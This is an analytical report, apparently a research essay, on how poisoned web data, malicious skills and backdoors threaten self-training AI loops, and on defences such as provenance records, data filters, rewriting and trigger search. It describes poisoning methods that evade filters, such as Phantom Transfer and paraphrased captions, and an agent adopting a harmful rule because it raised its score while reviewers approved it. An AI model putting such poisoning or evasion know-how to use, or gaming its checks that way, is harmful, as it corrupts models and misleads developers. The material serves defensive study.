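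An attacker who can only post comments on web pages has a harder time, because the agent has to find the comment and then store something based on it. A sealed agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine may never read the web. Attacks on benchmarks and skill libraries also require the poisoned material to be adopted by developers, who can choose their suppliers.

Poisoned code and instructions are much easier to inspect than weights. The largest increase that Wang and colleagues measured came from a library in which one skill had the agent "execute each instruction exactly once" when a file contained instructions. Anyone who read that skill could have spotted the problem, but the agents that learned through reinforcement learning had no such text to inspect.

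The reviewer has to check for security problems, though. SICA already had a committee of three model-based reviewers, which approved the harmful rule because it raised the score. In one run, the committee asked only for simpler wording, even though the agent itself had called the rule a "security anti-pattern". Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer instructed to veto security problems. It approved the first harmful change but required a safer version in the next round, after which the agent's solutions to ordinary tasks were safe.

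Repair is also easier in principle, but deleting only the attacker's submissions may not be enough, because the agent itself wrote EVOMAL's copies and they have new names. Insecure code that the agent has already delivered to other projects stays there. If a loop has since trained on the agent's work, the poison may have moved into the weights, and deleting the skill won't remove it from them.

Checking changes before the agent can use them would avoid much of this, but it takes time. Wu and colleagues propose quarantining every skill an agent writes until a trusted curator signs it. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in about two weeks, fewer than six a day, which one person could plausibly review. In the EVOMAL experiments, DeepSeek worked through 153 tasks in about half an hour and wrote a skill for each, about one every 12 seconds. No person could read them at that pace, so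 either the agent would have to wait for its new skills or its developer would have to leave most of the reviewing to software. Zhang and colleagues, who built Hyperagents, warn that self-modifying systems could eventually change much faster than people can audit them.

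## Self-training that does not depend on the open web

The best argument that poisoned web data would not hold back self-training is that a loop may not need new web data. It can learn from problems whose answers can be checked automatically, text saved before an attack began, or data the developer owns. These sources also have outside inputs, but most would be much harder for a stranger to change than a comment page.

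### A model that sets its own problems

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer needs problems and a way to check the answers, but not worked solutions. People usually compile the problems, and some may have taken them from the web.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without the collection. In their system, one language model both sets and solves programming puzzles. A puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is hidden. A typical round goes like this:

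1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program with an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a package from a blocked list, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, whatever Python returns counts as the correct output.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks its answers.
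4. Training rewards the model for its correct answers and for setting puzzles of a useful difficulty.

The reward for setting a puzzle is the share of attempts at it that the model fails, except that a puzzle the model never solves earns zero. A puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it always solves earns zero. Puzzles therefore tend to get harder as the model improves.

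This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparison model, which had used 57,000 human-curated examples. The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2, less than it gained from human-curated problems. The 3-billion-parameter model also seemed to level off after about 200 training steps on the kinds of puzzle it practised, so it is unclear how long a loop like this would keep improving a frontier model.

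The loop has no outside problem set for an attacker to poison, but several other things still come from outside.

| Outside input | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Poison its pretraining data before the loop begins |
| One seed program, which returns its input unchanged | Alter the developer's own files |
| Instructions to the model and the list of blocked packages | Alter the developer's own files |
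| Python and its packages | Corrupt software that the developer installs |
| Benchmarks that measure progress | Corrupt a public benchmark before the developer copies it |

The starting model is the most exposed of these, since it probably learned from a great deal of web text. Training with verifiable rewards wouldn't necessarily remove any poisoning from it, because the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data survived this kind of reinforcement learning almost unchanged. *Absolute Zero* also checks only what programs return. When the program is hidden from the solver, the model writes a description to guide the solver, and Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on that text. A poisoned model could repeat planted content there or in a program's comments, though the reward wouldn't encourage it.

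Packages are the closest thing here to the open web, because anyone can publish one. If a corrupted package returned wrong values, the loop would treat them as correct answers. But a developer can keep using a fixed set of inspected packages, and puzzles like these don't need the latest versions.

More ordinary loops use problems from an outside set. A planted problem with a wrong answer probably does little harm, because a model that never gives that answer is never rewarded for it. Tasks that the model can pass only by doing something harmful are worse, as the poisoned benchmarks in the previous section showed. Checks can also be faulty without an attacker. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

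### How much recent progress came from reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, as 凤凰网科技 reported. In this small comparison, heavier reinforcement learning went with a larger gain over GPT-4o (22 points) than better pretraining did (10 points).

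Broader trends are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI dates the change on its own index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast.

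Automatically checked problems contributed at most 22 points to o3's lead over GPT-4o, but this evidence doesn't show the exact amount. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that developers also use reinforcement learning to make models helpful, honest and harmless, which an automatic check can't fully judge. Developers also rarely publish where their problems came from.

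Pretraining has also become more important again. OpenAI's published figures give the loss as log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity described earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

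The mathematical results of 2026 seem to depend on both kinds of training. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) describes new results from an OpenAI system with independently checkable proofs. Such proofs are ideal for a self-training loop because a sound proof checker rejects a false proof no matter what the model learned from. But according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI links its breakthroughs in mathematics to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. In the post itself, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training on "a very large corpus of data". If so, a loop without web data would need a good model to start from, as well as continued improvements in pretraining to keep up with its rivals.

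### Pretraining on old text

Better pretraining doesn't necessarily require newer text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has described this as reaching a higher level of ability with the same computing or less, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). This description leaves the role of data unclear, because getting a better model from the same computing by choosing better text, whether new or old, would also count as algorithmic progress.

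Saved crawls probably hold enough text for pretraining for now. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic statements discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). By a common rule, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 10^26 operations would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues put the largest open web corpora at over 100 trillion tokens, so enough would remain even if filters removed four-fifths of the text. Developers often use more tokens per parameter, so the margin may be smaller, but they can train on good text more than once.

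Developers can also get more out of old text by filtering it again with a better model. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, which selects web text using a filter trained partly on a Llama model's judgements of educational value. This selection improved results on a general-knowledge benchmark by 12% and on a science benchmark by 24%. An attacker whose text is in a saved crawl can't rewrite it to get past the new filter, but the crawl still contains anything people planted before the developer saved it. The developer also has to save the text itself, because a list of addresses is open to the lapsed-domain attack.

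Licensed and in-house data are harder for outsiders to reach, but the known collections are much smaller. One open corpus includes 26 billion tokens of books, about 0.14% of the 18 trillion in the example above. A developer's own code can be very useful for training and as a private test. OpenAI, for instance, measures its models' log-perplexity on text from its own codebase. Records of how people use a product are also in-house data, but anyone with an account can influence them.

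### Agents that improve the training method

A loop can search for better ways to train instead of collecting more data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, assigned this search to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in August 2026. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception, inventing facts, and agreeing with users who are wrong.

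Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. In each round, every agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a table of results so far, searched the web, and wrote a training program that ran for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on several safety benchmarks and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents knew which benchmarks it used but never saw the test questions.

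The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

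In Chen and colleagues' setup, a monitor, also built on Claude, read each program and rejected it if its training data came from the agent itself, from a frontier or larger model, or from a benchmark. These rules still let the agents search the web, which they did before every attempt. An attacker could publish a method that raises the benchmark scores but also has a harmful effect that none of the benchmarks measure, though the monitor might detect it in the code.

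The agents trained small models rather than the one they ran on, so this wasn't self-training. But the study does show that a loop can make progress with little new data by running many experiments against a fixed set of tests. The tests have to be varied, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. A saved library of research papers could probably replace most of the web searches, though it would miss recent ideas. Starting the agents with a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results, which suggests that new ideas from outside may matter less than the number of experiments. But all the agents had read the same literature, so the study doesn't show how they would do without it.

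Some forecasts leave data out altogether. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling the labour alone makes progress 46% faster. A shortage of clean data could not slow progress in this model, but only because the formula has no term for data.

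### Where new web data still matters

Without new web pages, a model in a self-training loop can't learn about recent events, new software or changed prices. The developer can avoid much of this problem by letting the finished model search the web when a user asks a question, and keeping the transcripts out of training. This works less well for a coding model that needs to be fluent in a new programming framework, but the developer could train it on the framework's official documentation, which would be a narrower and safer source than the whole web.

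Learning to use the live web is harder offline. Agents can practise on saved or simulated sites, where the developer knows the right answer and can check it automatically. But real sites change their layouts, show pop-ups and contradict one another, and an agent that had practised only offline would probably handle these problems less well. It might also be easier to fool, unless the developer adds misleading pages to the practice sites.

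Models struggle with open-ended judgement even when developers use all the web data they want. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same report explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

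*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that an AI system is safe, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. A self-training loop that relied on such evidence to decide when to continue could go wrong even if its training data were clean.

These findings show limits on what a closed loop can do, but they are weak evidence that poisoned data slows self-training. New web pages rarely provide reliable evidence of whether a research idea was good, so a loop with access to them would still need experts or long experiments to judge it. If research judgement is what limits self-improving AI, removing poisoned data would not remove that limit.

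Excluding all new web data would therefore slow some kinds of improvement much more than others. Progress in mathematics, programming with established tools, and the search for better training methods would probably continue at close to its current pace, since it depends mainly on automatic checks, computing power and text that developers already have. General pretraining could also continue for some time, but would slow if developers needed much more text than their saved crawls contain. Models would gain built-in knowledge of recent events and new software only from data that developers licensed or selected by hand, and their skill at navigating the live web would improve more slowly.

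## What records of data origin can and cannot prevent

A developer who still wants fresh web data can track where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. The tools for this are cheap and stop several attacks completely, but they don't protect against text that was already malicious when it was first recorded, and most planted web text is malicious from the start.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

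A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing any part of the file gives a completely different code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. The curator of an image list can download each picture, compute its hash and publish the hash next to the web address. A developer who later downloads the picture computes the hash again and discards the picture if the codes differ. This stops the lapsed-domain attack, because any picture that the domain's new owner substitutes will fail the check. It also rejects pictures that a site has harmlessly resized or compressed, so fewer pictures on an old list remain usable over time.

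A hash does not stop a timed edit to Wikipedia, because the vandalism is already in the copy when anyone computes the hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends that such sites copy their articles in a random order or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them. Either way, the attacker has to keep the bad edit in place for longer, but a reviewer still has to recognise it as bad.

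Ordinary crawled pages are harder to protect. As the NSA points out, there is no curated original to compare them with, and a legitimate page can change by any amount between visits. A developer can hash each page on arrival, but this only protects the stored copy from later changes and won't detect a comment planted before the crawl.

A digital signature also identifies a file's source. The source signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This exposes impostors and altered copies on other servers. It would also stop someone who buys a lapsed domain from posing as the previous owner, whose key the buyer doesn't have, as long as the developer knows which key to expect. A valid web certificate isn't enough, since the buyer can get one for the same domain name. Signatures don't help if an attacker steals the key or if the source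 signs bad text.

A log records what happens to data after it arrives. Whenever a person or program filters, crops or translates an item, the log gains a signed entry describing the change. In an append-only log, each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that nobody can change an old entry undetected. The NSA recommends verifying the database before every training run and aborting the run if the check fails. This protects against insiders and intruders who try to add examples to a finished dataset. It doesn't stop an attacker who only publishes web pages, but once someone discovers a bad page, the log shows which training sets contain it.

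None of this would slow a self-training loop much, since a computer can hash a document far faster than a model can learn from it. An aborted run would cause a real delay, but an outsider would normally have to break into the developer's systems to trigger one.

### Content credentials

Content credentials put a signature and an editing history inside the file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In an example from the specification (C2PA, 2026), a camera writes statements about a photograph, such as which camera took it and where, together with a hash of the image. The camera lists these statements in a "claim", signs the claim and embeds the whole package, called a manifest, in the image file. Editing software can add a manifest for its own changes and keep the earlier ones.

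The hash in the manifest prevents someone from secretly altering the picture while keeping a valid credential, with some exceptions. The hash has to skip the part of the file that holds the manifest, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) objects that it can skip other parts too. The paper calls the resulting guarantee "weak file integrity" because changes to the skipped parts go undetected. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes another attack, in which someone removes the manifest and attaches a new one with different statements. The new signature may be valid, so the developer has to decide whether to trust whoever made it.

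An attacker can also remove the credential. Credentials are voluntary, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip them out. A missing credential is therefore no reason for suspicion.

Credentials for text are much newer. C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text documents in version 2.3 of the standard. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that a plain text file has nowhere to store a manifest, so the scheme encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 invisible characters. The credential can then survive copying and pasting, but they point out that the scheme breaks the Unicode standard's rules for those characters. A training pipeline that removes odd characters would probably remove the credential too.

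Version 2.4 adds a method for web pages, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The method puts the credential in a script or link element. Software that extracts a page's main text normally discards those elements, so a developer would have to check the credential before extracting the text and store the result separately.

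### A stranger's comment on a trusted page

Provenance records can show where a text came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true or harmless. C2PA's principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

If RT had signed its false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the signature would still have been valid. A developer who had decided not to train on Russian state media could have used it to find and exclude signed copies on other sites. But operations like Glassbridge, which republish state media under other names, have a strong incentive to leave the signature out.

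A comment on a reputable page raises a different problem. Suppose a newspaper signs its web pages, and a stranger posts a comment under an article. If the signature covers the whole page, the newspaper has vouched for text that it didn't write and may not have read. If it covers only the article, the only information about the comment's origin is an account name. The newspaper's reputation provides no evidence about the commenter in either case. Signing only the article is more useful, because a developer can then keep the article and drop everything else.

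Current pipelines mostly don't separate the two. Graf and colleagues propose, but did not test, "provenance-aware filtering", which would flag pages where people can post without an account, or give those pages less weight in training. Such pages appear to be a small fraction of the crawlable web, though Graf and colleagues call it significant. By their own counts, comment systems appear on 3.4% of pages, and about 23% of those accept posts without an account, which comes to about 0.8% of all pages. Dropping those pages would remove very little data, but it would also achieve less than Graf and colleagues imply, since an attacker can register accounts or publish on sites they own.

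Graf and colleagues also suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or filtering them separately. This looks more promising because it also covers comments by registered users and keeps the article. It wouldn't work for Reddit or Wikipedia, where users write nearly everything.

The remaining suggestion for the data pipeline is to compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added user text as riskier. This would give moderators time to delete spam before a model trains on it. But a fast self-training loop uses the web mainly as a source of new text, which this check would hold back.

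### What the security agencies advise

The NSA guidance calls lists of trusted sites "ad-hoc and insufficient" for crawled data and recommends consensus instead. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison a large number of them. This rule is harder to apply to text because comment spam and propaganda networks already put the same message on many sites. A developer would have to count independent owners instead of pages. The rule would also exclude facts that appear in only one place.

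The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data themselves not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Its guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The NSA also asks developers of large general-purpose models to make every effort to filter out malicious data, but concedes that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now.

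The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later in 2025, the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues showed that this does little against a simple backdoor, though it may still help against general degradation.

The agencies do not seem to have revised the 2025 guidance, but in March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries published an expanded version of separate guidance on AI supply chains. The New Zealand copy, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, states the limits of provenance more clearly. Hashes and signatures can show whether data matches what its source published, but not whether someone changed it before publication. The guidance therefore also advises organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked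 it for poisoning and other malicious content.

It also recommends giving real data more weight than generated data, to avoid bias from the generation process. For a self-training loop, this conflicts with avoiding planted text, because the open web is the largest supply of fresh real data.

### Little of the web is signed

The best available figures are for pictures on news sites. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, checks monthly which publishers keep the information attached to their photographs. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had recorded a signed credential on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Unsigned information was also rare. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* shows a creator's name on only 7.1% of the images, and anyone can edit that field.

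Comparable figures for text are hard to find. The share of text with credentials is probably lower than the share of images, since cameras and image editors had a head start of several years. Nearly all the text in older crawls must lack credentials, because the standard did not cover plain text until January 2026. C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of its credentials, but this count of organisations gives little idea of how much content they sign.

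Regulation might increase the share of AI-generated text that is marked. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark such text in a machine-readable way, which Constable and Hadley think may explain the hurry to cover plain text. They also expected Microsoft, at least, to argue that the rule should not apply to plain text. If companies did mark their models' output, developers could more easily limit how much of it enters a training set, which would help against model collapse. But an attacker who generates poisoned text with an open model can leave it unmarked.

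### Tracing synthetic data to its sources

The most useful record for model-written data lists the model, the prompt and the documents the model was given. Content credentials can hold something similar, since a file's manifest can refer to the manifests of the files it was made from. For training data, a plain table would be enough. An entry with 32-byte hashes of the item, the model, the prompt and five source documents takes 256 bytes, so a billion entries would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

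If a developer learns that a web page contained poison, deleting the page from the training set leaves behind everything a model wrote from it. With lineage records, a program can find every item that used the page as a source, then every item that used one of those, and so on. In the earlier example, where one popular page ended up in about 57 of a loop's 100 training transcripts, lineage records would identify all of them. They would also help find an agent's renamed copies of a malicious skill in a skill library, provided the agent logs which skills it read before writing each new one.

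These records could help even before anyone knows that a page is bad. If 57 of 100 examples depend on one page that strangers can edit, the developer can see this without reading the examples, and can limit how many rely on the same page. With a limit of five, an attacker aiming for 250 examples would need at least 50 popular pages. The limit would remove much of the advantage an attacker gains when an agent keeps retrieving the same few pages.

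Lineage records are much less helpful once a model has learned from the poison. Suppose a bad page led to 300 rewritten documents, and a model trained on them wrote 40 million answers for the next round. The developer can use the records to find exactly those 300 documents, but not to tell which of the 40 million answers the page affected. The experiments of Liang and colleagues suggest that very few of the answers would contain an ordinary backdoor's content. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, makes it harder to be sure that the rest are harmless. The developer has to discard all of the answers or accept some risk.

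The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a loop can track descent, since it has to record which agent produced which. But its 80 versions of a program are far fewer than the items in a large training set. It is unclear how many developers keep such records for the data in a large self-training loop. NCSC-NZ describes lineage tracking as still in development, and *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 papers, lists provenance and traceability among the directions for future research. Both suggest that full lineage records are not yet standard practice, though some companies may well keep them privately. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, and getting every tool in a pipeline to write the records consistently is probably harder.

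### The cost of accepting only vetted data

How much data a developer would lose depends almost entirely on how strict the rule is. The table gives rough figures for four rules, based on counts by Graf and colleagues. The figure for signed text relies on the assumption that text has credentials as often as IPTC's news images do.

| Rule | Data lost | What an attacker could still use |
|---|---|---|
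| Drop pages that accept comments without an account | About 0.8% of crawled pages | Registered accounts, the attacker's own sites |
| Drop every page with a comment system | About 3.4% of crawled pages | The attacker's own sites, wikis |
| Use no general web crawl | 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 | Timed edits to Wikipedia, errors by suppliers |
| Use only signed text | More than 99% of crawled text | Anything that a trusted source signs by mistake |

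Training only on signed text is not feasible for now. If 0.22% of a 100-trillion-token web corpus had credentials, 220 billion tokens would remain, about one-eightieth of the 18 trillion in the earlier example of a large pretraining run. The true share of signed text is probably smaller than 0.22%.

Giving up the general crawl would be nearly as drastic for open developers. Two other open corpora that Graf and colleagues mention, DCLM and FineWeb, consist entirely of crawled pages. Dolma 3 could lose a smaller share of its tokens than of its documents if the remaining documents are longer, as books and research papers usually are. The loss in model ability is harder to predict, because some crawled pages improve a model much more than others.

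Most developers who wanted vetted data would probably choose something in between, such as a list of approved sites within the crawl. If checking a site took ten minutes, a team of 50 people could check 100,000 sites in about two months. A large company could afford this, and the loop could keep training on the sites already approved in the meantime. But sites change hands, so the team would have to keep checking them, and strangers could still add text to the training data through open comment sections on approved sites unless the developer removed the comments.

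A list like this would also favour large sites in widely spoken languages. Graf and colleagues warn that in languages with less text online, an attacker may find it easier to make poisoned text a substantial part of a model's training data. Developers working in those languages therefore have more reason to be selective, even though they have the least text to choose from.

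## Filtering data, auditing models and rolling back

Even an approved site can carry planted text, so a developer who uses web data has to assume that some poison will get in. Developers can use provenance records to trace a bad page once they know it is bad, but to learn that they have to look for signs of poison in the data or the trained model. If they find those signs late, the only remedy may be to go back to an older model.

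### How good a filter has to be

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones were enough to create a backdoor. A filter that caught 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones would leave 25 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor in any model. It would also remove about 2.6 million clean documents along with 225 poisoned ones.

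People couldn't usefully review what the filter removed. At a minute per document, 50 full-time reviewers would need about five months, and only one in 11,600 of the documents they read would be poisoned. For the 18-trillion-token corpus in the earlier example, the same work would take about 1,500 person-years. So a developer would delete everything flagged. Losing a random 1% would make little difference, but filters tend to make mistakes on unusual text, so the deleted documents would probably include some of the rare material that models already tend to lose.

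The attacker would now have to get 2,500 documents to the filter for 250 to survive. The table adds such a filter to the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments. At that probability, an attacker posts about 26 comments for each one that reaches the corpus.

| Share of poison the extra filter catches | Documents that must reach the filter | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
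| 0% | 250 | 6,500 |
| 50% | 500 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 65,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 650,000 |

Bots could probably post 65,000 comments, but a campaign that size is easier to notice because all the comments have to teach the same behaviour.

Running the filter would hardly slow a loop that includes pretraining. A model uses about a third as many operations to read a token as to train on it. Having an 8-billion-parameter model read all 18 trillion tokens would take about 0.3% of the computing needed to train the 900-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

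### Garbled poison and fluent poison

Simple filters can catch 90% or more of some poisons. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models give a secret response to a secret prompt, although that pairing never appeared in the training data. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. They wrote each poisoned text so that learning from it would push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as learning the secret pairing. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

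The researchers did not try to make the poison look natural. The resulting text was word salad, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of it low quality. The researchers also recommend a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. Their evidence for this filter is weaker, because they report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but give no figure for clean text, and ordinary prose can score about the same.

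The documents behind the 250-document result were mostly random tokens, so they would probably fail a quality filter too. The backdoor that needs the fewest documents may therefore be one of the easiest to filter out.

Poisoned data is much harder to catch when it is fluent. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples that read like normal, on-topic ones. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples.

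A planted comment can also get through a filter because the rest of the page is good, which is why Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately. WordPress accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments that they found, so a developer could cover most of them with a rule for a single page layout.

Graf and colleagues suggest comparing a page across crawls, which works best against an attacker who needs quick results. A comment that has already appeared in two crawls looks like part of the page, and a new page has no earlier copy to compare it with. They tested neither measure.

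### Looking for patterns across the corpus

An attacker can make each poisoned example look normal, but the examples still have to train the model to do the same thing. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to filter collections of captioned images. If many unrelated pictures have captions that share an uncommon phrase, the captions resemble one another more than the pictures do. TraceGuard ranks every example by several measures of this kind and removes those near the top of several rankings. It works without knowledge of the attack or the amount of poison.

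Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data. The best rival filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned data and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard.

Detecting most of the poison did not always stop the attack. Against one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the detected poison left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of it left 1.6%. A filter that catches 90% of the poison is therefore enough only if the attacker hasn't planted much more than the attack needs.

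Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. Varying the wording of one attack's captions reduced detection to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another case, changing both images and captions reduced detection to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without filtering from 87% to 8%.

The main obstacle to using TraceGuard on a web corpus is probably the small share of poison. In tests of one attack at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. The rate in the worked example is about 0.0001%. TraceGuard also removed 5–20% of collections that contained no poison. It compares images with text, so it has no direct equivalent for text alone.

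### Poison that filters cannot see

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a poisoned dataset with no repeated phrase or false statement to detect. They adapted subliminal learning by telling a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed favourable to it. The remaining answers were short and looked harmless, but other models trained on them came to favour the target. GPT-4.1, for instance, named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites.

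The researchers tried 11 defences on the data. In the test most favourable to the defence, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, but it flagged only 1.4–5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. The same defences had caught every example of an older backdoor that relied on an odd trigger word. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more than the paper's phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. For Reagan, it cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% in GPT-4.1 mini, though the rate for the United Kingdom went up.

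A few web comments wouldn't be enough to carry out this attack. Most of the experiments used a fully poisoned fine-tuning set. When the researchers varied the mix, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike in the 250-document experiments. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

In a self-training loop, the current model may write all the training data for the next one, so the share can reach 100% without any effort from the attacker. But the teacher in the main experiments was following an instruction, and a learned trait may not spread as well. When the researchers induced the trait by altering the teacher's internal activity, the effect was much weaker, even though the resulting data openly praised the target. They found this confusing, and it is unclear how much of the effect a real loop would pass on.

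Developers can rewrite all the training data without first finding the poisoned examples. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) gave a rewriting model each fine-tuning example together with similar examples known to be harmless. Across five backdoors and four models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, compared with about 40–43% for rewriting without the harmless examples. In a timing test, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. That would noticeably slow a loop built from short fine-tuning rounds, and a backdoor that works 31% of the time is still a serious problem.

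### Searching a model for an unknown trigger

If the data passes every filter, the developer can still examine the trained model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied this problem for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a bad behaviour to the input that causes it, was more successful but needs far more computing. They conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete because the number of possible inputs is so large.

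In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) show how quickly the search for a trigger grows. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew what bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that adjust a string step by step until the model misbehaves never found a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that break the model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

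Trying candidates one by one did better. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, each on about 150 prompts, and the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. That takes 3.6 million prompts per model, which a large company could run. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Testing every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion prompts, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

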